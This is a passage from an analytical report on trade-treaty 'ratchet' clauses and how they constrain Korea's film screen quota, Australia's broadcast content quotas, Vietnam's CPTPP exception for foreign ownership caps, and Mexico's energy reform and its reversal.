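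In September, the film weekly Cine21 asked its social media followers about the quota, and 1,368 people answered. Of these, 25% wanted special screens such as IMAX exempted altogether, 34% wanted the quota applied there only when a Korean film in the right format was available, 22% wanted a different number of days or method, and 14% wanted to keep the present rule or tighten it (Kim Seong-hoon, 2026, *특별관의 스크린쿼터 적용에 변화가 필요하다*). The respondents chose to take part and most regularly used such screens, so the survey is weak evidence of what the Korean public thinks.

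An exemption for IMAX would be a loosening, and under the ratchet Korea could not reverse it. The same is probably true of a milder proposal, which is to count days for each cinema instead of each screen. For a cinema with *n* screens that open every day, let *d*ᵢ be the number of days on which screen *i* shows Korean films. The present rule requires *d*ᵢ ≥ 73 for every screen. The proposed rule requires only

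*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ ≥ 73*n*.

Any cinema that meets the present rule also meets the proposed one, but the proposed rule would let a cinema with ten screens show no Korean films on its IMAX screen and make up the 73 days on another. A later government that went back to counting by screen would take away an option that foreign distributors had gained. The government could argue that both rules require the same total, but a tribunal that looked at the burden on each screen would be unlikely to accept this.

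The Korean government used to count by cinema and switched to counting by screen after multiplexes spread, film professor Noh Chul-hwan writes in *적절한 개정의 필요* (2026). He proposes returning to counting by cinema, but weighting showings by time of day. Korean films would have to fill 20% of a cinema's capacity, measured in seats, days and showings. A showing at a popular hour would count as more than one showing, and an early-morning or late-night showing as less than one, so that cinemas could not meet the quota by showing Korean films only when few people attend.

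The weights make his plan harder to reconcile with the treaty. A multiplex that now meets the quota with morning showings would have to show more Korean films than before, so the amendment would tighten the quota for that cinema even though it gives others more freedom. If a tribunal judged the two parts of the amendment separately, the United States could accept the looser unit of counting and still object to the weights.

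The best-known defence of the present rule in this debate came from Kim Sun-ah, who heads an association of women in film. She pointed out in *한국영화에 주어진 73일의 스크린* (2026) that two Hollywood films took up 75.4% of all showings in the country on 10 August. She saw the shortage of IMAX seats as temporary because it involved one unusual film and one suitable screen. She also expected an exemption to backfire by giving producers less reason to make Korean films for IMAX. Neither she nor Noh, Yun or Kim Seong-hoon mentioned that the trade agreement would make an exemption permanent.

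### What Australia locked and what it left open

The United States regarded Australia's local-content rules for television as one of the few significant irritants in trade between the two countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-Australia Free Trade Agreement*. Under the 2004 agreement, Australia kept the rules but accepted limits on them. A Senate committee examined those limits in a report published by the Parliament of Australia, which includes the chapter *Local Media Content*.

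| Service | The most Australia may require | Can it restore a rule it has relaxed? |
|---|---|---|
| Main channels of free-to-air commercial television | 55% local programmes | No (Annex I) |
| Advertising on free-to-air commercial television | 80% local advertising between 6 am and midnight | No (Annex I) |
| Additional digital free-to-air channels | 55% on two of a broadcaster's channels, or on 20% of them if that is more | Yes, up to the limit (Annex II) |
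| Pay television | 10% of spending on each of five kinds of programme, with a possible rise to 20% for drama | Yes, up to the limit (Annex II) |
| Interactive audio and video | No fixed figure | Yes, subject to conditions (Annex II) |

Unusually, the Australian entries in Annex II have their own ceilings, so they work more like a standstill set at an agreed level. A government could halve the 10% requirement for pay television and later restore it, but could not raise it to 30%. To raise the drama figure above 10%, the government must first find that the existing requirement is too low to meet its goal, and consult affected parties, including the United States.

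The trade minister called the result excellent, arguing that it preserved every existing requirement and left room for higher ones on new services. The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), the industry's union, considered the new ceilings token. It calculated that spending 10% of a drama channel's budget on local work would fill only about 3.5% of the schedule. Trade officials answered that a spending rule at least funds new programmes, whereas a channel can meet a quota of hours with repeats.

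The industry objected to the ratchet mainly because it would make any quota cut granted in a downturn permanent. Australian drama costs more than imported drama, and the quotas had been much lower in the past, when the networks were losing money. If profits fell again, the networks would ask for a lower quota, and in the next downturn they would ask for a further cut. The industry therefore feared that the clause would lead to lower quotas over time, although nothing in it requires a government to make the first cut.

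Advertising is less of a worry. The broadcasting regulator told the committee that networks seldom used even half of the 20% of advertising time open to foreign advertisements, so about 90% was local. A government could lower the 80% requirement with little immediate effect, but it would give up the power to restore it if advertisers' habits changed.

In its submission on a trade agreement with Korea, MEAA later asked the government not to repeat the arrangement and to seek a cultural exception free of any standstill or ratchet. Australia's later agreement with the United Kingdom is less restrictive. Its schedule, published by DFAT, the foreign affairs and trade department, puts the free-to-air quotas in Annex II and lets Australia adopt "any measure" on them. In practice this gives Australia little extra freedom, because a quota above 55% would still break the agreement with the United States.

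### The changes of 2020 and 2021

Australia also used to set minimums within the 55%, known as sub-quotas, for drama, documentaries and children's programmes. MEAA argued to the committee that the treaty's ratchet prevented any increase in these sub-quotas. The regulator told the committee it had received advice that it could change them, and possibly raise them, as long as the total stayed within 55%. A summary by the Evatt Foundation partly supports the regulator, describing the reservation as allowing sub-quotas within the 55%. The committee concluded that probably only a dispute between the two governments would settle the question.

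In 2020 the Australian government suspended the sub-quotas because the pandemic had stopped production. From January 2021 it replaced them with a single points target but kept the 55% quota. A network can meet the target with its own mix of new drama, documentaries and children's programmes, and does not have to include any children's programmes.

The old disagreement matters for changes like this one. On the regulator's view, a later government could bring back a minimum for children's television, while MEAA's view is that the government gave up that power in 2021. The overall quota supports the regulator's view, because it leaves 45% of the schedule open to foreign programmes whatever the local part consists of. But MEAA's view also has support, because American studios sell more drama and cartoons than news, and a rule that brings back Australian children's programmes could reduce their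 sales even if the overall quota stays the same.

### Streaming services

The negotiators in 2004 did not know what internet television would look like. They reserved a right to ensure that Australian content would be readily available on "interactive audio and/or video services", and deliberately did not say how. MEAA worried that the phrase was too narrow to cover future technologies.

Australia used this leeway in November 2025, when Parliament passed a law requiring streaming services with at least a million Australian subscribers to spend 10% of their programme budget for Australia, or 7.5% of their Australian revenue, on new local programmes. The law covers drama, children's, documentary, arts and educational programmes. The 2004 entry for pay television has the same five categories and the same 10% figure. The drafters seem to have stayed close to a model that the United States had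 already accepted, though the match alone can't prove it.

If the law falls under the Annex II entry, Australia may relax the streaming rule and later tighten it again. A streaming service could still argue that the rule is more burdensome than the entry allows, but it could not rely on the ratchet.

### Do unchanged quotas show that the ratchet deters cuts?

Korea's 73-day film quota and Australia's 55% television quota have both survived a long time under a ratchet. Governments may have left them alone because they knew a cut would be irreversible, but the quotas' survival alone does not prove it.

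The Korean record gives this inference little support. The quota stayed at 146 days from 1985 to 2006 although no treaty locked it, and that is longer than the fourteen and a half years between the start of the agreement and the argument over *The Odyssey*. Only the absence of a cut could be a sign that the ratchet had an effect, because a standstill would also have blocked increases.

A rough calculation shows how weak a sign it is. In the 46 years before the agreement took effect, Korea cut the quota twice, in 1970 and 2006. If cuts came at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in fourteen and a half years would be

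e^(−2 × 14.5 / 46) ≈ 0.53.

If the ratchet deterred every cut, the chance of the quota staying unchanged would rise to 1. The unchanged quota is therefore less than twice as likely under complete deterrence as under none. The estimated rate of cuts is unreliable because it rests on only two cuts, neither of which was random. American pressure led to the second, and that pressure eased once the United States had secured the reduction in the treaty. This is another reason to expect few cuts after 2012, with or without a ratchet.

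There was pressure to loosen the rule. The Asia Business Daily's *Worst Times for Theaters Amid COVID-19... Screen Quota Adds to Woes* reported in 2021 that cinemas were struggling to find enough Korean films during the pandemic, and that one manager said special screens should have been exempt from the start. The quota stayed at 73 days, but filmmakers had held mass protests over the previous cut, which is reason enough for a minister to avoid another. Kim Sun-ah would also have had good reason to use the ratchet in 2026 if it were important to the Korean debate. Officials may still have considered it in private.

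Australia's experience does not clearly show that the ratchet clause deterred cuts. In 2021 the government removed the sub-quotas, whose status under the treaty was doubtful, but kept the 55% quota, which the ratchet clearly covered. It may have done so because it worried about making an irreversible cut, or it may only have wanted to help the networks. News, sport and light entertainment all count towards the 55%, and networks would show plenty of these anyway. The sub-quotas forced them to pay for drama and children's programmes, so removing those helped them more than cutting the 55% quota would have.

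The steady 55% also counts against the industry's 2004 prediction that the ratchet would lower the quota. Neither country's record contains a case that would show deterrence, in which a government wanted a cut, could have overcome its own film industry's opposition, and dropped the plan because a successor could not undo it.

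## Vietnam's three-year exception in the CPTPP

For three years, Vietnam could have tried a smaller film quota and restored the old one if the results were bad, which Korea cannot do. Like Korea, Vietnam requires cinemas to show domestic films. They must make up at least 20% of screenings each year, a rule Vietnam listed in its Annex I schedule, which Global Affairs Canada publishes. The other CPTPP governments agreed to exempt Vietnam from the ratchet from 14 January 2019, when the agreement took effect there, until 14 January 2022.

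### What the annexes required

Annex 9-I sets out the exception for investment, and Annex 10-C for services sold across borders. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) publishes their full texts in the agreement's chapters *Investment* and *Cross-Border Trade in Services*. Both annexes have three paragraphs, with almost the same wording.

Paragraph (a) replaces the ratchet with a standstill. Vietnam could therefore loosen a restriction in 2019 and tighten it again in 2021, as long as it was no stricter than at entry into force.

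Paragraph (b) protects foreign firms that have already acted on a looser rule. Vietnam could not withdraw "a right or benefit" from a firm that had taken "any concrete action" in reliance on it. Under a footnote, concrete action includes investing money or other resources in starting or expanding a business, and applying for permits and licences, so a firm could gain protection before it had bought or built anything. This goes further than the protection for investors in Annex II sectors, which only stops a government from forcing foreigners to sell investments they already hold.

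Paragraph (c) required Vietnam to send the other governments the details of any tightening at least 90 days in advance, even if paragraph (a) allowed it. They could not veto the change. Vietnam did not have to publish these notices, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it tightened its rules under the exception.

Paragraphs (b) and (c) could work against each other. If foreign firms learned of a planned tightening, they had up to 90 days to apply for licences under the old rule, and an application counts as concrete action. Neither annex requires the firm to have acted before Vietnam gave notice. By the time the stricter rule took effect, many of the firms it targeted might have been exempt.

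In the ratchet notation, Vietnam had to keep *r*ₜ ≤ *r*₀ for foreign firms in general, but for a firm that had acted on a looser rule *r*ₛ, the limit was *r*ₛ. Two foreign firms in the same industry could therefore have different rights, depending on when they had acted. The CPTPP governments wrote this result into the treaty for Vietnam, whereas Sands found nothing in NAFTA to suggest that its governments wanted it for oil companies off Newfoundland.

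A third annex, 11-C, repeats the exception for financial services. In the text published by Global Affairs Canada, it protects foreign companies that sell financial services into Vietnam from abroad, but its reliance test mentions only "the investor or covered investment". A foreign insurer that sold into Vietnam without investing there might therefore have failed the test.

### The airline cap before and after January 2022

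Vietnam's Annex I entry for airlines limits foreign investors to a combined 30% of a Vietnamese carrier. In November 2019, ten months into the exception, the government issued a decree raising the cap to 34% from 1 January 2020, according to UNCTAD's *Further opens air transport businesses* (2019). The treaty did not require the increase.

| Possible change to the 34% cap | From 1 January 2020 to 13 January 2022 | From 14 January 2022 |
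|---|---|---|
| Cut to 30% for investors who had not acted on the higher cap | Lawful with 90 days' notice | Unlawful |
| Cut to 30% for an investor who had bought shares, or applied for a licence, in reliance on the higher cap | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Cut to 25% | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Increase to 49% | Lawful, and reversible until the exception ended | Lawful, but permanent |

The 34% cap became binding automatically when the exception ended and the ordinary ratchet began to apply. The legal cap was 34% at the time, so an increase that Vietnam could have reversed on 13 January became permanent the next day. The Annex I entry still gives the figure as 30%.

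Because of the notice period, Vietnam had to tell the other governments by mid-October 2021 if it wanted to restore the 30% cap before the deadline.

The three years also ran from the date the treaty took effect, not from the date of each loosening, so the airline cap had a trial of about two years. A rule that Vietnam loosened in November 2021 had no usable trial, because the notice period was longer than the time left, and anything loosened since has had none either. UNCTAD's 2006 study warned that a government may learn only later that it needed a restriction. The exception met only part of that concern, because it gave Vietnam time to learn about only its early changes, and a country can go on opening its markets for decades.

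Even in two years, the government could learn little about the effect of the airline cap. The pandemic disrupted air travel for most of that time, and foreign ownership was far below the limit at the two carriers with published figures. Quang Minh (2024), in *Vietnam ministry opposes higher foreign ownership of local airlines*, reported that foreign investors held 5.93% of Vietnam Airlines in October 2023 and 17.32% of the low-cost carrier Vietjet at the end of that year. Both holdings would have been legal under the old cap of 30%. The Japanese company ANA Holdings held most of the foreign stake in Vietnam Airlines, but with 5.62% of the shares, it could hardly have claimed to rely on the increase to 34%.

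### Who can enforce the ratchet

If Vietnam lowered the airline cap today, an investor from another CPTPP country could bring an arbitration claim. The cap falls under the investment chapter, and the services chapter excludes airlines' transport services.

The claim might not be worth much. Under Article 9.29 of the investment chapter in Global Affairs Canada's edition, an investor who was still trying to buy shares when the cap fell can recover only losses "sustained in the attempt to make the investment". Those losses would probably include legal fees and the cost of studying the airline, but not the profits the investor had hoped to make. The tribunal also cannot order Vietnam to suspend the new cap while the case continues.

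Under Annex 9-J, an investor that claims in a Vietnamese court that Vietnam breached the investment chapter cannot later take that claim to arbitration. The same rule applies in Chile, Mexico and Peru. In the Newfoundland dispute, the oil companies brought a case under Canadian law in the local courts before going to arbitration. An investor in Vietnam could still do the same if it relied only on Vietnamese law in court.

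Governments have some control over how tribunals read their schedules. If Vietnam claimed that an Annex I entry protected a new rule, it could have the tribunal put the question to the CPTPP Commission, where the member governments meet. The Commission has 90 days to answer, and its interpretation binds the tribunal. If the Commission issues no interpretation, the tribunal decides the question itself.

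A footnote that DFAT reproduces rules out investor arbitration over the services chapter, including Annex 10-C, so only governments can enforce that chapter. This matters even to foreign companies with a business in Vietnam, because the chapter's market access duty also covers services they provide locally. Suppose a Japanese company owns 49% of a Vietnamese shipping firm. The company could go to arbitration itself if Vietnam cut the foreign ownership cap to 40%, but it would have to persuade the Japanese government to act if Vietnam limited the number of shipping firms.

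It was less clear what investors could enforce during the exception. Suppose Vietnam had returned to the 30% airline cap in 2021 and applied it to an investor who had already acted on the higher cap. Paragraph (a) would still have exempted the cut from national treatment, because that exemption does not depend on compliance with paragraph (b). The investor would have had to claim under paragraph (b) directly. But apart from claims over some contracts and authorisations, investors can claim only for breaches of duties in Section A of the investment chapter, and the annexes come after Section B. The investor could reply that Annex 9-I modifies an article in Section A, and that the governments expressly ruled out arbitration over Annex 10-C but not over Annex 9-I. The investor seems to have the better argument, though a tribunal could reject it.

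Two governments can also change these rights between themselves. When the United Kingdom signed up to the CPTPP in July 2023, it agreed with Vietnam on how both dispute procedures would apply to investment screening (UK government, *UK Vietnam side letter on investment screening*, 2023).

### The trade ministry's warning

On 11 May 2022, almost four months after the exception ended, Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade explained the ratchet to all ministries and provincial governments in Official Letter 2538, *Lưu ý nguyên tắc Ratchet trong cam kết dịch vụ* (2022). The letter describes the ratchet as a rule against "going backwards". The ministry asked officials to take care when writing, amending or applying rules and when issuing licences, so that their decisions would fit Vietnam's plans for each sector and avoid disputes with foreign firms.

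The ministry wrote in a footnote to the letter that if an official grants a licence on better terms than Vietnam promised in the treaty, Vietnam has amended the restriction in practice. On this broad reading, a province that let a foreign company own 60% of a river transport business, where the schedule allows 49%, might bind the whole country to 60%.

The treaty does not clearly support this. It refers to "an amendment to any non-conforming measure", and one generous licence does not obviously amend a measure. It also compares a new rule with the law just before it, whereas the ministry compared the licence with the treaty commitment. In the Newfoundland case, Canada argued against a milder version of the ministry's argument, and the majority limited what the regulator could demand, but only for projects it had already approved.

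But the ministry's reading makes more sense for Vietnam than it would for Canada. In 16 of the 36 entries in its Annex I schedule, Vietnam named no law and listed only "administrative measures". If the listed restriction is an official practice, changing that practice could amend the restriction. A foreign investor could also quote the letter against Vietnam. *Official letter No. 2538/BCT-DB notes the Ratchet principle* (WTO Center, July 2022) summarizes the letter in English.

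The letter shows that the trade ministry took the ratchet seriously, but it is weaker evidence that officials became slower to open markets. The ministry did not tell them to avoid loosening restrictions, and its advice would also help them avoid tightening a rule by mistake. But the footnote does give licensing officials a reason to refuse a company's request for generous terms, because a concession to one company could bind the country.

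The letter came too late to affect how Vietnam used the exception. An official who first learned of the ratchet from the letter could no longer reverse any restrictions the government had loosened since 2019.

Years earlier, Vietnam's negotiators had worried that the ratchet would spread too far. One entry in the schedule bars foreign companies from opening branches in most sectors, but under a note to that entry, lifting the ban in one sector does not oblige Vietnam to lift it in all of them. A similar note covers state trading companies. By limiting how much Vietnam gives up when it opens one part of its economy, these notes make a cautious government more willing to open it.

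### Whether the ratchet made Vietnam more cautious

A simple test would be to count how often Vietnam loosened its Annex I restrictions before and after January 2022. The count would have to leave out changes that the treaty required, because they don't show whether Vietnam was willing to open a market voluntarily. For example, Vietnam had promised to drop its limits on foreign ownership of electronic games businesses after five years, and to stop requiring a test of local economic need before a foreign retailer opened a second shop.

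Airlines provide better evidence, because Vietnam had not promised to raise its cap on foreign ownership there. An early draft of the 2019 decree would have raised the cap to 49%, as the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins (2018) reported, but the government settled on 34%. It may have been wary of a commitment it could not undo, but it could have adopted 49% in January 2020 and still had almost two years to reverse the increase.

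Control of the airlines is a more likely reason. A shareholder with more than 35% can block important decisions, according to Việt Nam News' *Balance critical as Việt Nam considers higher foreign ownership in aviation*, and a 34% cap is just below that threshold. The transport ministry, which drafted the decree, said the new cap would attract foreign capital and protect domestic investors, according to SGGP's *Foreign investors permitted to hold 34 percent stake at Vietnamese airlines*.

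The question came up again in 2024, when Bamboo Airways, a struggling private carrier, asked for a 49% cap. The planning ministry advised the prime minister to be careful. It argued that Vietnam's WTO commitments left the country free to open its domestic market as it chose, and that a higher cap could affect local airlines' market share. It also pointed out that Vietnam had previously allowed 49% and then lowered the limit. Việt Nam News dates that cut to 2016, but Vietnam's treaty schedule attributes the 30% cap to a 2013 decree.

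Vietnam had once tried a 49% cap and reversed it, and under the CPTPP it could not do so again. That gave the ministry a good reason to mention the ratchet in its advice, two years after the trade ministry's letter. Neither Quang Minh nor Việt Nam News reported that it did, though the journalists may have left out that part of the advice. But if the letter had changed how officials thought about opening markets, a ministry arguing against a higher cap would have been the first to use this argument.

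The Ministry of Construction has since proposed raising the cap to 49% in a draft decree under the civil aviation law. It argued that domestic shareholders would keep control and that airlines needed the capital. Critics quoted by Việt Nam News worried about sovereignty and national security, but the article does not mention that the increase would be irreversible for investors from CPTPP countries. The proposal suggests at least one ministry was willing to make a large, permanent change in a sector it considered strategically important.

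## Mexico's energy opening of 2013 and its reversal

Mexico opened its energy industry in 2013, while NAFTA's ratchet was in force, and then reversed much of the opening. Critics argued that the ratchet made the reversal unlawful. Their argument is weak under NAFTA and stronger under the two agreements that followed, but neither agreement stopped the government.

Those two agreements are the CPTPP and the 2020 successor to NAFTA, which Canada calls CUSMA and the United States calls the USMCA.

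### Opening the power market and closing it again

Mexico expropriated foreign oil companies in 1938 and nationalised electricity in 1960. Until 2013, two state companies dominated the energy industry, Pemex in oil and the Federal Electricity Commission (CFE) in electricity. *North American Energy in the Crossfire* (Garcia Sanchez and Coleman, 2022) explains that foreign firms could sell services to these companies but could not become their partners.

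NAFTA left this arrangement in place. Its Annex 602.3 reserved oil and gas production, refining, pipelines, nuclear power and the public supply of electricity to the Mexican state (International Trade Administration, 2023). Foreign companies could own power plants only to generate electricity for their own use, to generate it from the heat of an industrial process, or to supply CFE. In the first two cases, they had to sell any surplus to CFE.

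In December 2013 Mexico amended Articles 25, 27 and 28 of its Constitution, and new energy laws followed in 2014. The reform created a wholesale electricity market, split CFE's activities into legally separate businesses and strengthened the independent regulators, according to *Progress or Setback* (López-Velarde Bolán, 2026). Private companies could now compete with CFE in generating power and sign contracts to explore for and produce oil, although the state still owned the oil in the ground. Mexico then listed the new energy laws in its Annex I schedule to what became the CPTPP.

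Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who became president in December 2018, wanted to restore the state companies. His government published amendments to the electricity law on 9 March 2021. Ocampo (2021), in *The undoing of Mexico's competitive liberalization*, describes four main changes:

- The grid operator would no longer take the cheapest power first. It would start with CFE's hydroelectric plants, then take power from CFE's other plants, then from private wind and solar farms, and last from private gas-fired plants.
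- CFE's older plants could earn clean energy certificates, which had previously rewarded only plants that opened after August 2014.
- CFE's supply business no longer had to buy electricity through auctions.
- The regulator could revoke older permits for private self-supply if companies had obtained them by fraud.

Mexico's main business federation estimated that the law threatened $26 billion of private investment in renewable energy.

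Under López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, Mexico then published a constitutional amendment on 31 October 2024 that changed the same three articles as the 2013 reform. Laws that followed in March 2025 require CFE to supply at least 54% of the electricity fed into the grid each year, which leaves private generators at most 46%.

| Date | Change | What private generators could do afterwards |
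|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | NAFTA takes effect | Generate for their own use or sell to CFE |
| December 2013 and 2014 | Constitutional amendment and new laws | Compete with CFE in a wholesale market |
| March 2021 | Amended electricity law | Sell in the market, but mostly after CFE |
| October 2024 | Constitutional amendment | Take part, but without prevailing over CFE |
| March 2025 | New electricity law | Supply at most 46% of the electricity in the grid |

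### Did NAFTA's ratchet apply to energy?

Ocampo argued that NAFTA locked in the reform automatically. The treaty had a negative list and a ratchet, so once Mexico opened a sector, even on its own initiative, the opening became part of the agreement. The Mexican Institute for Competitiveness (IMCO), a think tank, made the same argument a year later against an earlier constitutional bill. IMCO's *The Energy Reform bill, North American competitiveness and USMCA* repeats some of Ocampo's wording, so the two papers are hardly independent support for the claim.

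The text of the ratchet gives the argument some initial support. In the investment chapter published by the International Trade Administration (2023), Article 1108(1) exempts existing measures listed in "Annex I or III", and its rule on amendments covers both lists. Annex III lists the activities reserved to the Mexican state. For electricity, it names Articles 25, 27 and 28 of the Constitution and the old electricity law. If the 2013 reform amended these measures, any later amendment had to leave them at least as open as the reform had made them.

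Another part of Annex III supports Ocampo's argument. Under Section B of the International Trade Administration's *Schedule of Mexico* (2023), if Mexico allows private investors to own businesses in a reserved activity, it may limit the foreign share and describe that limit in Annex I, where the ordinary ratchet would apply to it. This suggests that an activity leaves the state's list once Mexico opens it to private owners.

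But Article 1101(2) gives a government the right to perform the activities in Annex III "exclusively" and to refuse investment in them. This right covers whole activities regardless of how open the law was before, so it works much like an Annex II entry. The ratchet doesn't limit this right because it applies only to the exemptions in Article 1108.

Annex 602.3 is an even bigger obstacle because its list of reserved activities prevails over any inconsistent provision of NAFTA. Under Article 1112, other chapters also prevail over the investment chapter if they conflict. A tribunal that found a conflict between the energy reservation and the ratchet would therefore have had to apply the reservation.

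The claim is weakest for oil exploration. Section B provides that private participation through contracts does not affect the state's reservation, and the 2013 reform let companies explore for oil through contracts. Ocampo has a stronger case in electricity, where private firms could own the plants and sell to other buyers. Still, the energy annex probably preserved Mexico's right to close the market again, because the governments gave it priority and set no date for it to expire.

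Another difficulty is that the ratchet protects only duties such as national treatment. A state monopoly that excludes Mexican and foreign companies alike does not obviously treat foreigners worse than locals. A foreign generator could compare itself with CFE, a Mexican company, but Mexico could reply that a public utility with a duty to supply households is not in like circumstances. Ocampo and IMCO treat opening the sector to private companies as the same as opening it to foreign ones.

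The choice between a ratchet and a standstill would have mattered if NAFTA's duties had applied. The 2025 law still lets private plants sell in a market, which the 1994 rules did not allow, although Annex 602.3 set no cap on the private share of generation. A standstill based on 1994 would therefore have allowed much of the reversal, whereas a ratchet would have made the more open rules of 2014 the baseline for judging each change.

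NAFTA ended on 1 July 2020, eight months before the 2021 electricity law, so any challenge to that law had to rely on a later agreement.

### What Mexico listed in the CPTPP

The CPTPP is more useful to the critics because Mexico wrote its CPTPP schedule after the opening. The electricity entry in DFAT's *Annex I Schedule of Mexico* lists the constitutional decree that opened the industry and parts of the laws that carried it out.

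The entry protects several local preferences. Contracts to build or run the public transmission and distribution network must include a minimum share of Mexican content. CFE's board may set similar requirements for its other purchases. Companies that hold electricity permits must be incorporated in Mexico.

None of this reserves power generation to CFE, gives CFE's plants priority on the grid or guarantees CFE a minimum market share. According to Ocampo, Mexico's reservations in Annexes I and II cover planning and control of the grid and public transmission and distribution, but not generation. The Annex I entry for electricity therefore does not protect the 54% rule if that rule breaks a CPTPP duty.

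It most plausibly breaks the market access duty, which applies even when a limit on suppliers treats foreign and domestic firms equally. That avoids the problem of comparing a foreign generator with CFE. Mexico could still argue that the duty does not apply because a power station produces a good rather than a service.

The oil entries give the state much more discretion. Only the nation may explore for and produce oil, either through rights it assigns to Pemex or through contracts. The energy ministry chooses the type of contract and may give Pemex a direct stake in some contracts. López Obrador's government stopped auctioning new oil contracts, which it could do without amending any of the listed laws. Under these entries, officials decide how much of the industry to open to private companies, much as the Newfoundland regulator decided how much research spending to require.

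The ratchet adds very little to this version of the argument. Mexico's market was already open when the CPTPP took effect in December 2018, so a plain standstill would have protected the opening just as well. The ratchet was needed only between the reform and that date, and for nearly all of that time the president was Enrique Peña Nieto, whose government had made the reform and did not want to undo it.

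### How Article 32.11 borrows the limits of other treaties

The United States withdrew from the TPP in 2017 and has no rights under the CPTPP, but Article 32.11 of the USMCA indirectly gives the United States some of its benefits. The article, which is reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023), applies to Mexico's duties on investment, services and state-owned companies.

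The article is worded as a permission, although Ocampo and IMCO present it as a lock. Mexico would normally have to meet every obligation in a sector where it has made no specific reservation. The article lets it impose restrictions there anyway, but only if they are consistent with the limits in its other treaties.

A panel would first check that Mexico had made no specific reservation for the sector in the USMCA's Annexes I, II or IV, the last of which lists exceptions for state-owned companies. It would then look for matching duties in agreements that Mexico had ratified before the USMCA took effect, and work out what Mexico's reservations allowed under each one. The strictest of those limits would apply to Mexico.

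If *a*ⱼ is the most severe restriction that treaty *j* allows, the limit under Article 32.11 is

*L* = min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ).

If one treaty let Mexico reserve all power generation for the state and another did not let it reserve any, Mexico would have to follow the stricter treaty.

The article is awkwardly drafted, and read literally, its permission would be worthless. It refers to "the least restrictive measures that Mexico may adopt or maintain" under Mexico's other treaties, and the least restrictive option for any government is no restriction at all. It makes more sense to compare the most restrictive measures each treaty allows. The formula is based on this reading, and Ocampo and IMCO use roughly the same one.

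The CPTPP counts because Mexico ratified it in 2018, but a modernised agreement with the European Union does not, because Mexico had only agreed its outline by July 2020. It is less clear whether Article 32.11 carries over the CPTPP's ratchet as well as its limits. The phrase "under the terms of applicable reservations" suggests it does, since the ratchet is one of the terms on which Mexico may keep an Annex I restriction. If so, each time Mexico loosened a restriction listed in the CPTPP, it would also lower the limit the United States could enforce.

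An American complaint about the 54% rule could therefore take this route, provided that Mexico had no specific USMCA reservation for generation. A panel would have to interpret a schedule to the CPTPP, which the United States never joined. Canada is a CPTPP member and could bring a complaint under that treaty directly, and Canadian investors could bring arbitration claims under the CPTPP's investment chapter.

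Ocampo also identified a complaint that does not depend on a ratchet clause. The USMCA requires state-owned companies to buy and sell on commercial terms and without discrimination, and requires regulators to treat them and their competitors impartially. A rule that makes the grid operator take CFE's power before a competitor's cheaper power is hard to reconcile with these duties. Mexico could again seek an exception under Article 32.11, which also covers state-owned companies.

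### Mexico's answer from sovereignty

López Obrador maintained that energy was not part of the USMCA. His government based this on Chapter 8, which recognizes Mexico's ownership of its oil and gas. *The USMCA and recognition of the Mexican State's ownership of hydrocarbons* traces the chapter's single article to a renegotiation with López Obrador's incoming administration in 2018.

In the short chapter *Recognition of the United Mexican States' Direct, Inalienable, and Imprescriptible Ownership* (International Trade Administration, 2023), the United States and Canada recognise that Mexico owns all the oil and gas under its territory and that it "reserves its sovereign right to reform its Constitution and its domestic legislation". The Embassy of Mexico summarised this as full recognition of the country's sovereignty and its capacity to change its laws, including the Constitution.

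Ocampo objected that the chapter concerns oil and gas and does not mention electricity, the subject of the 2021 law. Ocampo also pointed out that the other two governments gave their recognition "without prejudice to their rights and remedies" under the agreement. The embassy's summary of the sovereignty point leaves out this condition.

The first objection is less decisive than it looks, because the sentence about reforming the Constitution is not limited to oil and gas, and Mexico could argue that it covers any reform. The second is harder to answer, because if the other countries keep all their remedies, Mexico may change its law but they may still seek any remedy the treaty allows. A country also cannot excuse a treaty breach by citing its own constitution, so moving the rules from an ordinary law into the Constitution in 2024 did not improve Mexico's position.

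Financier Worldwide's *Protection of investments in oil & gas under the new USMCA* describes the chapter's purpose as more political than legal. That seems right, because the chapter let López Obrador tell Mexican voters that he had protected the country's oil, while the United States and Canada gave up very little.

Mexico's best legal answer would have been NAFTA's energy annex, which expressly prevailed over the rest of that treaty. Chapter 8 of the USMCA contains no such rule.

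### Complaints without a ruling

On 20 July 2022 the United States requested formal consultations with Mexico, the first stage of a dispute under the USMCA. The US trade representative, Katherine Tai, complained that American companies "continue to face unfair treatment in Mexico". Canada supported the request the same day and sought its own consultations. Garcia Sanchez and Coleman call this the first time since the 1938 expropriation that foreign governments had begun official proceedings against Mexico over its energy policies.

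The two governments could have asked for a panel after 75 days. IMCO had expected this to be easier than under NAFTA, where a government could block a case by refusing to accept panelists. The USMCA uses lists of panelists agreed in advance. But when Mexico amended its Constitution more than two years later, neither government had requested a panel to decide whether the energy changes broke the agreement.

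If a panel had ruled against Mexico, it could not have struck down the law. The United States and Canada could have withdrawn trade benefits of equal value, for example by raising tariffs, until Mexico complied or settled. Whether retaliation is worthwhile depends on what else they want from Mexico. An energy company cares mainly about its own losses, but its government may prefer to save its leverage for migration or drug enforcement.

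Investors can bring claims without their government, but the USMCA gives many of them less protection than NAFTA did. According to IMCO, American investors with government contracts in electricity, oil and gas, and a few other industries kept NAFTA's full protection, including the right to claim for indirect expropriation, in which new rules make an investment unworkable without the state seizing it. Other American investors can claim only for discrimination and outright expropriation. They must also start in a Mexican court and wait for a final decision or for 30 months to pass.

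This division could penalise the companies that relied most on the 2013 reform. Under the older system, a private plant typically sold its power to CFE under a long-term contract. A newer plant that sells in the wholesale market with only a permit may have no government contract, and so may fall into the less protected group.

IMCO also pointed out that investors could bring claims under NAFTA until June 2023, because the USMCA kept the old arbitration procedure open for three years. In July 2024, however, a majority of the tribunal in *TC Energy v. United States*, a case about the Keystone XL oil pipeline, decided that this extension did not cover government actions taken after NAFTA ended. Other tribunals may disagree, but the decision weakens any attempt to use NAFTA's ratchet against the law passed in March 2021.

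Mexican courts did much more to delay the reversal. Companies immediately challenged the 2021 law, and a judge suspended it within weeks. In April 2022, seven of the eleven Supreme Court justices found central parts of the law unconstitutional, one vote short of the eight needed to strike them down. The companies' individual cases continued, and in January 2024 a chamber of the court ruled in favor of a group of the companies.

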